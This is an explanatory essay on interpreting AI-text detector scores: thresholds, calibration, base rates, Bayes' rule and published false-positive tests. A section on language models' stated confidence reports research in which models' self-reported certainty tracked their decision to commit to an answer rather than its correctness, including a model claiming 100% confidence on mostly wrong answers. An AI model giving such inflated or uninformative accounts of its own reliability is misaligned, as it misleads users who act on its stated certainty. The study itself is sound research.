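# How to present classifier scores so that they are not read as verdicts about people

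## Scores, labels and conclusions about people

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input, such as a text, a face or a social media account, to one of several classes. It usually returns a number along with the class, and when the input comes from a person, people tend to read the number as a finding about that person. Suppose a student hands in an essay for a course that forbids AI use. The instructor pastes it into a text detector, a classifier that separates human writing from machine writing, and it returns "87% AI".

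Readers disagree about what a figure such as 87% means. One instructor takes it as the chance that the student cheated, and another as the share of the text that a machine wrote, which would leave 13% for the student. A colleague who remembers a similar figure from the company's advertising assumes that it is the detector's general accuracy. Some readers conclude that the student is guilty simply because the number is high. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) starts from almost the same scene, with 98% on the screen, and adds the possibility that the percentage is only a model score "transformed until it resembles a probability".

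*Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) describes Botometer, a public tool that scored Twitter accounts for signs of automation. Early users commonly took a score of 0.3 to mean that 30% of similar accounts were bots, or that the account was 30% automated. Both readings were wrong, and they persisted despite an explanation on the website.

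The percent sign does not clarify a score, because it means different things in different products. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* describes the company's percentage as a probability about the document, while Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* describes a share of the text. In this example, the essay's 87% is a score for the whole document. Bot detectors, medical models, lie detection, face recognition and risk scores have the same problem as text detectors.

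### From a score to a label

The *score* is the number that the classifier returns for one input, here 0.87. It may or may not be a probability, but it can be used to rank inputs. By the model's measure, an essay that scores 0.87 looks more like machine writing than one that scores 0.60. Chambers and Kelley (2026) note in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that people often read a detector's score as the model's degree of certainty, and warn that this can mislead.

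Somebody has to choose a *threshold*, the cut-off above which a score becomes a label or a flag. The *label* is the class name, such as "AI-generated", that readers then see in place of the score. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's essay gets that label, and so does a classmate's essay at 0.51. With a threshold of 0.95, neither does, although the essays are the same. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page, warns that 0.5 is a poor choice, however natural it looks, when one kind of error is worse than the other or when one class is rare. Both conditions could easily hold in a misconduct case. Choosing a threshold is therefore partly a judgment about how bad each kind of error would be. *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), an essay from Vanderbilt University's biostatistics department, objects that a ready-made label takes that judgment away from the person who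 has to decide.

That person may not even know who set the threshold, because either the provider or the builder of the application can set it. The *provider* is the company or group that supplies the classifier. The *application* is the product or procedure that someone else builds on it, such as a university's rule that every essay scoring above 0.8 goes to the misconduct office.

The class also needs a definition. An earlier version of *Is That Text AI or Not*, a guide from the detector company Originality.ai, counted a text as AI-generated if a person wrote it and an AI system then heavily edited it, but as original if a person wrote it after using AI for research. Under this definition, if a student drafted every paragraph and then had a chatbot heavily edit the text, the result would count as AI-generated.

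In Schnell's formalization, Z is the whole history of how a document was produced and X is the finished text. Whoever labels the training data applies some rule, Y = g(Z), which reduces that history to one label, and the classifier predicts Y from X. Its predictions can be very accurate even if g has little to do with what the instructor wants to know.

### Errors, base rates and calibration

A flag is a *false positive* if the student wrote the essay unaided, and a *false negative* occurs when the detector does not flag an essay that a machine wrote. Nobody can tell from the score of 0.87 alone whether the flag on this essay is an error, since that depends on how the student produced it.

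The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written essays that the detector flags. It depends on the threshold and on which labels count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on admissions essays. Both had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted. When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence levels, the rate rose about tenfold. They could not estimate false negatives in the same data because they had no record of which applicants had used AI.

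An instructor with a flagged essay needs to know the *predictive value*, which is the share of flagged essays that are AI-generated. It depends on the *base rate*, the share of all the essays checked that are AI-generated. If hardly anyone in the course used AI, most of the flagged essays may be by honest students, even with a good detector. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation.

*Calibration* is the agreement between scores and frequencies. If the detector is well calibrated, about 87% of the essays that it scores at 0.87 are AI-generated. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) explains the idea with rain. If a model predicts a 90% chance of rain on many days and it rains on only 70% of them, the model is overconfident, but nobody could tell this from a single day. Similarly, one essay cannot confirm or refute a score of 0.87, because checking the score requires counting outcomes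 over many cases.

### Three statements about one essay

The instructor might now make any of three statements.

1. The score: the model returned 0.87 for this essay.
2. The rate: of the essays that get such scores, 78 in every 100 are AI-generated. (The figure is invented.)
3. The verdict: this student had a machine write the essay and broke the rules of the course.

A *verdict* here is a conclusion that a particular person did or is something, and others may act on it. An instructor who silently lowers a student's grade has reached a verdict, even without a court or committee.

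The score is the easiest of these to establish, because anyone with the same text and model version can usually check it. The statement of the score remains true even if the student wrote every word.

A single run of the detector cannot provide this rate. Somebody has to collect essays of known origin, run the same model over them, and count how many of those with scores near 0.87 were AI-generated. The collection also has to resemble the instructor's essays in the kind of writing, the kind of writers and the base rate of AI use. As Schnell points out, scores that fit a collection of half human and half machine texts need not fit a classroom where AI use is much rarer or much more common. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) cautions, in the context of medicine, that validating a classifier does not automatically validate the risk that someone computes from it, the summary on the screen, or the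 classifier's use in a decision.

Even if the instructor has a solid rate of 78 AI-written essays in every 100 with similar scores, the other 22 had human authors, and the rate does not show which group this essay belongs to. The rate also describes texts, so it cannot by itself support a verdict about a student's conduct. Schnell separates three steps in that inference: from statistical resemblance to a kind of source, from there to what a particular person did, and from there to a breach of the rules. Each step needs its own evidence or assumptions. A student may have written an essay but used forbidden help, or may have used a permitted grammar tool and still be the author. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detector scores alone were not enough to reconstruct the edits to a text or to determine how much of the ideas and effort belonged to the author.

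The last step requires knowing the rule, which is not in the essay. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) tells customers that there is no universal threshold for taking action. It suggests that a result of 40% might call for investigation if a policy allows AI for brainstorming but not for drafting, and that even 15% likely does if the policy bans AI from every part of the process. Turnitin likewise leaves findings of misconduct to human judgment and the institution's own policies.

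A plagiarism checker can point to the matching source, and anyone can compare the two texts. AI detectors cannot cite evidence of that kind, as Chambers and Kelley observe, so the instructor needs other evidence about the student. The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* calls the output of Turnitin's detector "information, not an indictment". It advises instructors to compare the essay with the student's earlier work and to ask the student to talk through the research and the writing. Draft histories and notes can help too. None of this evidence is infallible. Schnell concedes that a student's performance in an oral examination also depends on time pressure and verbal fluency.

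The score can still be useful evidence. If the rate is high and comes from comparable essays, it gives the instructor a good reason to start that conversation. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* describes the intended use as "a single data point rather than a definitive response". *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of a Korean writing rubric, states that its aggregate patterns do not establish who wrote any individual essay and give no basis for disciplinary decisions. However, some of its results are grades for writing quality, which are much weaker evidence for an accusation than the output of a purpose-built detector.

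Statisticians have long drawn similar distinctions. Richard Royall separated the question of what the data are evidence for from the questions of what to believe and how to act. Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) discusses his work critically. Deciding how to act involves consequences that the data don't measure. For example, a formal inquiry can hurt a student who is later cleared. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites earlier research in which students who had faced proceedings for contract cheating (paying someone else to do the work) described "mess, stress and trauma".

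The closest parallel is in forensic science, where Biedermann, Champod and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities*, separate the question "whose DNA is this?" from "how did it get there?". The rarity of a DNA profile helps in judging whether a stain came from a suspect. Judging whether the suspect punched the victim, or only shook hands with the person who did, requires knowing how DNA transfers between people and surfaces, how long it persists, and how much was already there. The researchers argue that courts without guidance risk treating an answer about the source as an answer about the activity.

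But they want forensic scientists to go beyond reporting the source and help with the question about activity, using experiments on transfer, because otherwise the court will guess. Anyone who proposes to report a classifier's score and leave the rest to the reader has to answer this argument. For essays, the equivalent experiments would measure how different ways of using AI change the score, and the early results are not encouraging. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, permitted editing triggered flags, while "humanization" (rewriting machine text to pass as human) reduced detection of AI-labeled text to below 4%. These figures are rough, because the labels were proxies and nobody had verified that the light edits changed only grammar. But if they are even approximately right, a high score is a poor guide to which kind of help a student used.

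### Face-value reporting

*Face-value reporting* means saying what the model computed and how often such scores have been right, without adding a conclusion about the person. For the student's essay, with invented figures, it might read: "The detector gave this essay a score of 0.87 for the class 'AI-generated'. In a test on 2,000 first-year essays, half of them machine-written, 78 of every 100 essays with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 were AI-generated." The instructor can see that half the test essays were machine-written and ask whether the proportion is similar among their own students' essays. "This student probably used AI" would not be face-value reporting, even with the "probably", because it draws a conclusion about the student from data about texts, without any information about the student.

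The name is easy to misunderstand because, in everyday English, taking something at face value means accepting it as it appears, often with a warning against doing so. Dictionary.com's entry *at face value, take* gives the example of a manufacturer's advertisements, which one should not always take at face value because manufacturers exaggerate. An instructor who takes "87% AI" at face value in that sense believes it and goes looking for the student, which is close to the opposite of what the term means here. The older, literal sense fits better. According to the same entry, the phrase has referred since the 1870s to the sum printed on a banknote, stock certificate or bond, and one can report that sum correctly without promising that anyone will pay it.

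A face-value report still has to include how often similar scores have been right. If nobody has measured this for scores near 0.87 on essays like this one, the report should give the score and state that its reliability for such essays is unknown.

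## What the number on the screen measures

Several kinds of model could have produced the student's 0.87, and each computes its number in a different way.

### Where a number between 0 and 1 comes from

A *random forest* consists of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, such as whether the average sentence has more than 20 words, and then votes for one class. The score is the share of trees that voted for the class, so if 435 of 500 trees vote "AI-generated", the essay scores 0.87. (Some software averages class shares inside the trees instead of counting votes.) The trees learn from overlapping samples of the same training essays and tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among 435 trees is much weaker evidence than agreement among 435 independent judges would be.

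*Logistic regression* multiplies each measured feature of the essay by a weight and adds up the results. The total, z, can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 1.9 gives 0.87.

A neural network that sorts texts into classes usually computes one raw number, a *logit*, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. For class k, with the sum running over all classes j:

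p(k) = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

If the essay gets a logit of 2.4 for "AI-generated" and 0.5 for "human", then e^2.4 is about 11.02, e^0.5 is about 1.65, and the softmax score for "AI-generated" is 11.02 / (11.02 + 1.65), or about 0.87. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so it gives the same result as the sigmoid of that difference, 1.9.

The way these numbers are computed does not make any of them a probability. The softmax outputs add up to 1 because the formula divides each term by the sum of the terms, and an untrained network with random weights would also return 0.87 if its logits happened to be 2.4 and 0.5. Valeriy Manokhin, writing as valeman, makes this point to programmers in *The fallacy of predict_proba*, named after the Python command that returns these outputs. Programmers often pass them straight into thresholds and cost calculations.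 A higher score means that more trees voted for the class or that the logit was larger, but only measurement can show whether the scores are calibrated.

Training pushes scores toward frequencies because the usual training objective penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In standard logistic regression, the average score over the training data equals the share of positives there. But the average can be right while the high scores are too high and the low ones too low. In addition, a neural network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve on the objective by making its logits more extreme, which raises its scores on new essays without making it any better at classifying them.

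### Testing and repairing calibration

A calibration test sorts cases that the model did not see in training into groups by score, and compares the average score in each group with the share of positives. For the invented test of 2,000 first-year essays in the previous section, the full results might look like this:

| Score range | Essays | Average score | AI-generated essays | Share AI-generated | Gap |
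|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 800 | 0.05 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 400 | 0.50 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.87 | 156 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 600 | 0.97 | 564 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

A *reliability diagram* plots these groups as points, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of positives on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, all its points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for the 0.8 to 0.9 group lies below it, because the share of AI-generated essays in that group is lower than the average score. With 200 essays in the group, chance typically moves the share by about 3 percentage points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 9.

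The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = (800 × 0.05 + 400 × 0.00 + 200 × 0.09 + 600 × 0.03) / 2,000 = 0.038

The average gap is under 4 points, but the instructor's essay is in the group with a gap of 9. The ECE also depends on how the tester groups the essays. Suppose the 400 essays in the middle consist of 200 that scored about 0.3, of which 40% were AI-generated, and 200 that scored about 0.7, of which 60% were. The scores are about 10 points too low in the first half and 10 points too high in the second, so the errors cancel in the combined group. Splitting that group raises the ECE to 0.058, although the model and the essays haven't changed. A low ECE also doesn't show that a classifier is useful, because a program that gave every one of these essays a score of 0.5 would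 have an ECE of zero.

The usual fix is to rescale the model's output without changing the model. *Platt scaling* takes the raw total z and fits a new sigmoid, σ(a × z + b), choosing a and b so that the new scores best match the known outcomes in a held-out set of cases. *Temperature scaling* divides all the logits by a single number, the temperature T, before the softmax. With T = 1.5, the essay's difference of 1.9 shrinks to 1.27, and its score falls from 0.87 to 0.78, which matches the share of essays in that group that were AI-generated in the test. But a single T can't correct every part of the scale, since the same T would lower a score of 0.97 to 0.91, although 94% of the essays in the top group were AI-generated.

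With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of the cases. For example, essays at 0.87, 0.60 and 0.51 move to 0.78, 0.57 and 0.51 (the last one drops by less than 0.01). The same is true of any *monotone* rescaling, in which a higher input always gives a higher output. Platt scaling is monotone as long as a is positive. Such rescaling therefore leaves the AUROC unchanged. The AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If the detector gives an honest student's essay a higher score than a machine-written one, recalibration of this kind cannot reverse their order, and can only make the scores reflect more accurately how often such errors happen.

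Much of the concern about neural network scores goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017), which compared an image classifier of 1990s design with a much deeper modern one. The old network's scores roughly matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its scores exceeded its accuracy, and temperature scaling removed most of the excess. The result does not apply to all neural networks, though people still cite it as if it did. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that some newer designs were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated image classifiers. The age or size of a network is therefore a poor guide to whether its scores are too high.

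Anyone who recalibrates a score should check the result on fresh cases, as they would with the original. Manokhin describes a 2026 benchmark he co-wrote, which tested five calibration methods on 21 classifiers for tabular data. No method was best everywhere. Platt scaling helped less consistently than more flexible methods, and both it and isotonic regression, another standard technique, sometimes made strong modern models worse. Manokhin sells a book and a course on calibration, and results for tabular data may not carry over to text detectors.

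### Why good calibration may not survive new kinds of input

Recalibrated scores are also reliable only for cases like those in the test. Suppose the detector, recalibrated on first-year essays, is now used on lab reports. Students write lab reports in short, formulaic sentences, so the detector gives high scores to many that students wrote themselves. Perhaps only 40% of the lab reports that score 0.78 are AI-generated. The temperature of 1.5 that was right for the essays doesn't correct this, because the relationship between a text's wording and whether AI wrote it is different for lab reports.

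A softmax over "human" and "AI-generated" must give the two labels scores that add up to 1, even if the input is a shopping list. Input outside the detector's stated scope therefore still gets a score that looks like any other, with no warning. *Pangram 4* (Utomo, 2026) describes this problem from the standpoint of a company that runs a detector on large volumes of text.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested several methods on increasingly altered data. Calibration generally got worse as the inputs moved away from the training data, and good results on ordinary test data did not reliably predict good results on the altered data. Temperature scaling fitted to the original data did not prevent this decline. Minderer's team later found that calibration still worsened in newer image models, but less.

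Detector companies acknowledge a similar limit on accuracy. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the model card for one version of that detector, distinguishes between tests on held-out examples from the training datasets and tests on entirely new sources, and only tests on new sources show how well the model generalizes. It lists bullet points, technical manuals, templated writing and dense equations among the inputs more prone to false positives. In the developers' own tests, the detector flagged human-written poetry about 25 times as often as human academic writing in English, though both rates were below 0.5%.

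### Percentages that are shares of a text

The numbers discussed so far could be interpreted as probabilities. Some products display a percentage that was never meant as a probability, and calibration as described above does not apply to it.

Sheridan College uses Copyleaks, another AI detector, and tells its instructors that the percentage is the portion of the document that the software flagged as likely AI-generated, not a confidence score. A score of 100% therefore means that the software flagged the whole document, not that the text is certain to be AI-generated. Copyleaks may add to the confusion in its 2024 FAQ, where it describes a report with both highlighted passages and a "confidence level".

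Mistaking the share of text flagged for a probability can mislead in either direction. An instructor who reads a 20% share as a 20% chance will probably drop the matter, although the detector may have flagged a fifth of the essay on strong evidence. A 100% share can be misread as certainty when it may rest on weak evidence about every paragraph.

Turnitin's percentage is also a share, but of the *qualifying text*, which means prose sentences in paragraphs. According to Turnitin, the model does not reliably detect AI writing in poetry, scripts, code, bullet points, tables or annotated bibliographies. If a submission has 1,000 words of prose and 500 words of tables, a result of 40% refers to 400 words, or about 27% of everything the student handed in. The flagged share includes text that the model judges to be machine-written and then altered by a paraphrasing tool. For results from 1% to 19%,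 the report shows an asterisk in place of a number, because the company found more false positives in that range. (Reports from before July 8, 2024 may still show the number.)

An estimate of the share of a text that is AI-generated can be uncertain as well. The University of Kansas put the margin of error for the AI-detection tool that Turnitin launched in 2023 at about 15 percentage points either way, so a score of 50 could mean anything from 35 to 65. That margin doesn't give the chance that the student used no AI.

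GPTZero's percentages express the model's confidence in its classification of the entire text. In one of the company's examples, a human article that ChatGPT had polished scored 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. GPTZero explains these figures as times out of 100, so 57% is the confidence that the article was a mixture, not the share of it that came from a machine.

### How Pangram's percentage changed

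Pangram has used both meanings. In February 2025, its chief executive, Spero, told teachers in *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI* that a result of 99% AI meant the company was 99% confident that AI had generated some portion of the text, not that AI had generated all of it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), a study that used version 2 of the detector, likewise describes a probability for each segment of an article, followed by an overall confidence score and a label.

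Version 3 replaced that overall figure. Pangram withdrew the fields for average and maximum "AI likelihood", and in its migration guide told customers to use "quantity fields instead of aggregated confidence scores". Pangram's *AI Detection* defines the new fields as the fractions of the text that the software classifies as AI-written, AI-assisted and human-written. The company's 2026 results pages use percentages in the same way. On one page, which shows 85% of the text as likely AI-generated, Pangram explains that a score of 30% on a ten-page paper likely means that about three pages have patterns typical of a language model. Pangram 4, released in July 2026, still returns three fractions, now weighted by the number of characters.

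A "99% AI" screenshot from early 2025 could therefore come from a long text with one machine-written section, while the same figure in 2026 refers to nearly the whole text. Anyone who keeps such a result as evidence should also record the date and model version.

The reader also may not know whether the percentage includes AI-assisted text. The sample output in the programmers' documentation shows 70% AI-written, 20% AI-assisted and 10% human text. In its March 2026 customer guide, Pangram describes the percentage as covering AI-generated or AI-assisted writing, which would give this document a score of 90%. A results page that counts only AI-generated text would show 70%.

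Each segment also gets a score between 0 and 1. Utomo quotes the formula from the Pangram 4 model card: the model's probability for "AI-Generated" plus half its probability for "AI-Assisted". The score is therefore neither a share nor a probability. A segment can score 0.62 with 0.62 on AI-generated and 0.38 on human, or with 0.30 on AI-generated, 0.64 on AI-assisted and 0.06 on human. The same score can thus go with very different probabilities of unaided human writing. Version 3.3 had already rescaled its segment score so that the labels changed at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. This makes the number easier to read, but a score of 0.75 marks the boundary for "AI" and doesn't imply that 75% of such segments are machine-written.

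Pangram reports confidence separately, as high, medium or low. According to Utomo, the model card describes this as a measure of how sharply the model's internal distribution peaks on particular labels, not a calibrated probability. Readers therefore can't infer from a "high" rating how often the label is right.

Pangram's percentage does not always match the share of AI text that the documentation says it measures. The essayist deBoer tested it in 2026, after a reader accused him of using AI, and described the results in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*. He added 71 words by ChatGPT to 239 words he had written in 2017, so the correct share was 23%, but Pangram returned 100% AI with high confidence. It also classified a 300-word section of one of his essays as entirely AI-written, the full essay of about 5,000 words as entirely human, and smaller pieces of the flagged section as human.

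*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026) describes similar observations from trials, and the reports it reproduces came from version 4.1. Unchanged sentences moved into a different category when the text around them changed. Utomo traces this to the software reading a long text in overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that a passage's label depends on what else is in the window.

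Neither set of trials measures how often this happens. deBoer was looking for contradictions, and Las Vergnas presents his trials as counterexamples, not as a performance test. But the trials do show that a reader can't treat the displayed share as a measurement of individual sentences. Spero concedes part of this in EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text*, where he describes mixed writing as the hardest case and says that an entirely AI-written passage may not register as 100% AI.

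Detectors for other purposes also separate how much from how sure. Amazon's filters for harmful content return a severity score, which AWS's *Score definitions* explains as how strongly the content matches a category such as hate or insults, not how sure the model is. Its filters for sensitive information return a confidence score. An application can rename the scores its provider supplies. The exam platform Inspera, which builds on Pangram, displays an "AI Authorship score" as a percentage or a risk level, depending on the institution's settings. According to Inspera's *AI Content Prediction (Pangram)*, the "AI Confidence Score" appears only after the examiner clicks "Details".

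### Confidence that a language model states

An instructor without a detector might paste the essay into a general chatbot and ask whether a machine wrote it. If the reply is "Yes, I'm 90% sure", the model generated the 90% as text, in the same way as the rest of the reply. It is not a share of votes or the softmax score for a class.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what a language model's stated confidence measures. Eight models answered questions from standard benchmarks and rated their confidence on a ten-step verbal scale and, for some models, also from 0 to 100. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and either committed to it, which would supposedly show it to a user, or replaced it with "I don't know". The models had no information about this second step when they gave their ratings. Kumaran could then compare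 how well the same rating predicted whether the answer was correct with how well it predicted whether the model would commit to it.

The ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. In the four models that answered without writing out their reasoning first, the ratings separated right from wrong answers only weakly, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.68. The models' internal probabilities for the chosen answer option, after temperature scaling, separated them better on the same questions, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80, and did not consistently predict the decision better than correctness.

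This gap alone does not prove much. If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict that decision better than it predicts correctness, even if it is a noisy estimate of being right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the verbal ratings that overlapped with the internal probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49. In one model, Gemma 4, Kumaran also shifted the internal state associated with stated confidence, and the model's later decisions shifted with it.

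The argument is weaker for models that reason at length before answering. Their internal probability for the final answer captures only part of their uncertainty, and in four of the seven available comparisons, stated confidence predicted correctness better. But stated confidence can also carry almost no information about whether an answer is right. On one set of exam questions, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 in more than 98% of cases, although all four models tested there without written reasoning got fewer than half the answers right. Rescaling could lower those 100s to a more realistic number, but it could not separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

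Kumaran's questions had known answers and were not about who wrote a text, so the results don't show how often chatbots are wrong when used as AI detectors.

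## How base rates change the meaning of a flag

An instructor with a flagged essay wants to know how likely it is to be AI-generated. That probability depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is the proportion of all essays checked that are AI-generated. Bayes' rule combines these rates to give the probability.

### Bayes' rule for a flagged essay

The calculation needs three numbers: the base rate, b, the false positive rate, f, and the *detection rate*, d, which is the share of AI-generated essays that the detector flags. Correct flags then make up d × b of all essays, and false flags make up f × (1 − b). Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the predictive value, and this is Bayes' rule:

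P(AI | flag) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that an essay is AI-generated, given that the detector flagged it.

Take 10,000 essays and a detector that catches 90% of the AI-generated ones:

| False positive rate | AI-generated essays | Correct flags | False flags | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 90 | 91% |
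| 1% | 100 (1%) | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 (10%) | 900 | about 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 (1%) | 90 | about 1 | 98.9% |

When a detector with a false positive rate of 1% is used at a base rate of 10%, ten out of eleven flags are right. At a base rate of 1%, slightly more than half of the same detector's flags are wrong. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the same fall in the base rate hardly matters, so a low base rate is a serious objection only to some detectors. As a rough guide, most flags are right if the false positive rate is far below the base rate, and many are wrong if the two are close.

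A detector with a 1% false positive rate flags only 1% of honest students, but many of the students it flags may still be honest. If 1% of essays are AI-written, 99 of the 189 flagged essays have human authors. Someone who reads the false positive rate as the chance that a flagged essay is human-written has confused P(flag | human), which is 1%, with P(human | flag), which is 52%. Statisticians call this mistake transposing the conditional, and lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy.

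Bayes' rule is easier to apply in odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and a flag multiplies the odds by d / f:

odds of AI after the flag = b / (1 − b) × d / f

The ratio d / f is the *likelihood ratio*, and it measures how strong the flag is as evidence. For a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the ratio is 90. A flag then turns odds of 1 to 9 into 10 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 into 90 to 99. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the ratio is 9,000.

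The same method works for a score. In the invented test of 2,000 essays, half of them AI-generated, 156 AI-generated and 44 human-written essays scored between 0.8 and 0.9. The likelihood ratio for a score in that range is 156 / 44, or about 3.5. If only 10% of the essays in the student's course are AI-generated, the probability for an essay at 0.87 is about 28%, not the 78% from the test. (This assumes that AI-generated and human-written essays in the course get such scores as often as those in the test did.)

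### Base rates in real courses

Instructors rarely know the base rate, and it can change quickly. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a survey of UK undergraduates in which the share who put AI-generated text straight into their submissions rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. If those were the base rates for essays, the predictive value of the detector with a 1% false positive rate would have risen from 74% to 92%. In the 2026 survey, 94% of the students used generative AI in some way for assessed work, so the base rate also depends heavily on how much help counts as "AI-generated".

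The base rate can also change a lot within a single course. In a 2026 blog post, *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a teacher describes running about 50 reading responses per semester through Pangram. The detector flagged 6% as AI or mixed in 2023 and 42% in the fall of 2025. In the spring of 2026, the teacher checked every response, told the students so, and gave zeros for AI-written work. The flagged share fell back to 6%. The teacher doesn't know whether students used less AI or hid it better. Either way, the detector makes fewer correct flags than it did in the fall and about as many false ones, so each flag is weaker evidence that a student used AI.

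An institution can put an upper bound on the share of flags that are false without knowing the base rate. A detector with a false positive rate of f wrongly flags at most a share f of all essays, so if it flags a share F in total, at most f / F of its flags are false. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, GPTZero labeled 29.4% of the essays from 2025 as AI with high confidence, but only 0.1% to 0.3% of those from the years before ChatGPT. If its false positive rate hasn't risen since, at most about 1% of the 2025 flags were false. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags only 2% of essays, up to half of its flags could be false.

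### False positive rates in tests

The best-known false positive rate for AI-text detectors is now out of date. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them, but they did far better on essays by US pupils. At that false positive rate, a flag is almost worthless. Even if a detector caught 90% of AI-written essays, a flag would raise the probability that an essay was AI-written from 10% to only 14%.

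Commercial detectors have improved enormously on that. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago comparison, tested three of them and an open-source baseline, an older detector built on the language model RoBERTa. They used 1,992 human-written passages in six genres, all from before 2020, and had four language models write passages to match. These are the false positive rates at three thresholds:

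| Detector | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.10% | 0% | 0% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.27% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| RoBERTa baseline | 97.7% | 95.0% | 89.9% |

GPTZero's rate did not change because the human passages it misclassified scored near the top of the scale, as did most AI passages. This matters to an institution that wants to cap false positives. When Jabarian and Imas set the cap at 0.5%, GPTZero could meet it only at thresholds where it missed every AI passage. Under the same cap, OriginalityAI missed between 1% and 23%, depending on which model wrote the text, and Pangram missed less than 0.4%.

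Shorter texts produced more errors. For this comparison, the researchers tuned each detector's threshold to each genre to maximize the detection rate minus the false positive rate. On novel excerpts, which averaged 967 words, the false positive rates were 0% for Pangram, 0.25% for OriginalityAI and 0.45% for GPTZero. On Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, they were 0.5%, 1.7% and 2.4%. On restaurant reviews of under 50 words, the rates were 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, but there were only about 30 such reviews. The choice of threshold also mattered. Pangram's tuned thresholds for both kinds of review were below 0.01, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged none of the 1,992 passages, including the short ones.

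The research group Epoch AI tested versions of the three commercial detectors available in June 2026. The human-written texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, or about 4%, and 16 of those were among the 165 passages of fiction. In the Chicago test, the same company's detector had flagged only one novel excerpt in 400. The two tests used different versions, thresholds and texts, so neither figure is a general error rate for fiction.

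The largest of these tests on human writing is in Nakajima and Mizuno's *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). They gave Pangram 5,000 abstracts of scientific papers from 2009 to 2018, and it flagged one. They also gave it abstracts rewritten by 23 language models, 400 from each. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

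Such misses only slightly lower the predictive value of a flag. With one false flag in 5,000 and a base rate of 1%, the predictive value is 98% if everyone who uses AI uses GPT-5, and 91% if they all use Muse-Glimmer. But the misses make the absence of a flag almost no evidence that AI wasn't used. If 10% of abstracts were Muse-Glimmer rewrites, about 8% of the unflagged ones would be too.

All these tests compare human writing with text that a model wrote or rewrote from start to finish. Many students submit something in between, such as an essay in which a chatbot fixed two paragraphs, and a false positive rate for wholly human text doesn't apply to those essays. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test of Turnitin on 81 sample essays. The results suggest that detectors may overstate minor AI use and understate heavy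 use.

### How certain a predictive value is

Pangram's record in these tests is close to perfect, but a sample without errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, first checked Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts. Neither misclassified any, and the study reports a false positive rate of zero. If the true rate were 1.8%, a sample of 200 would still produce no false positives about one time in 40.

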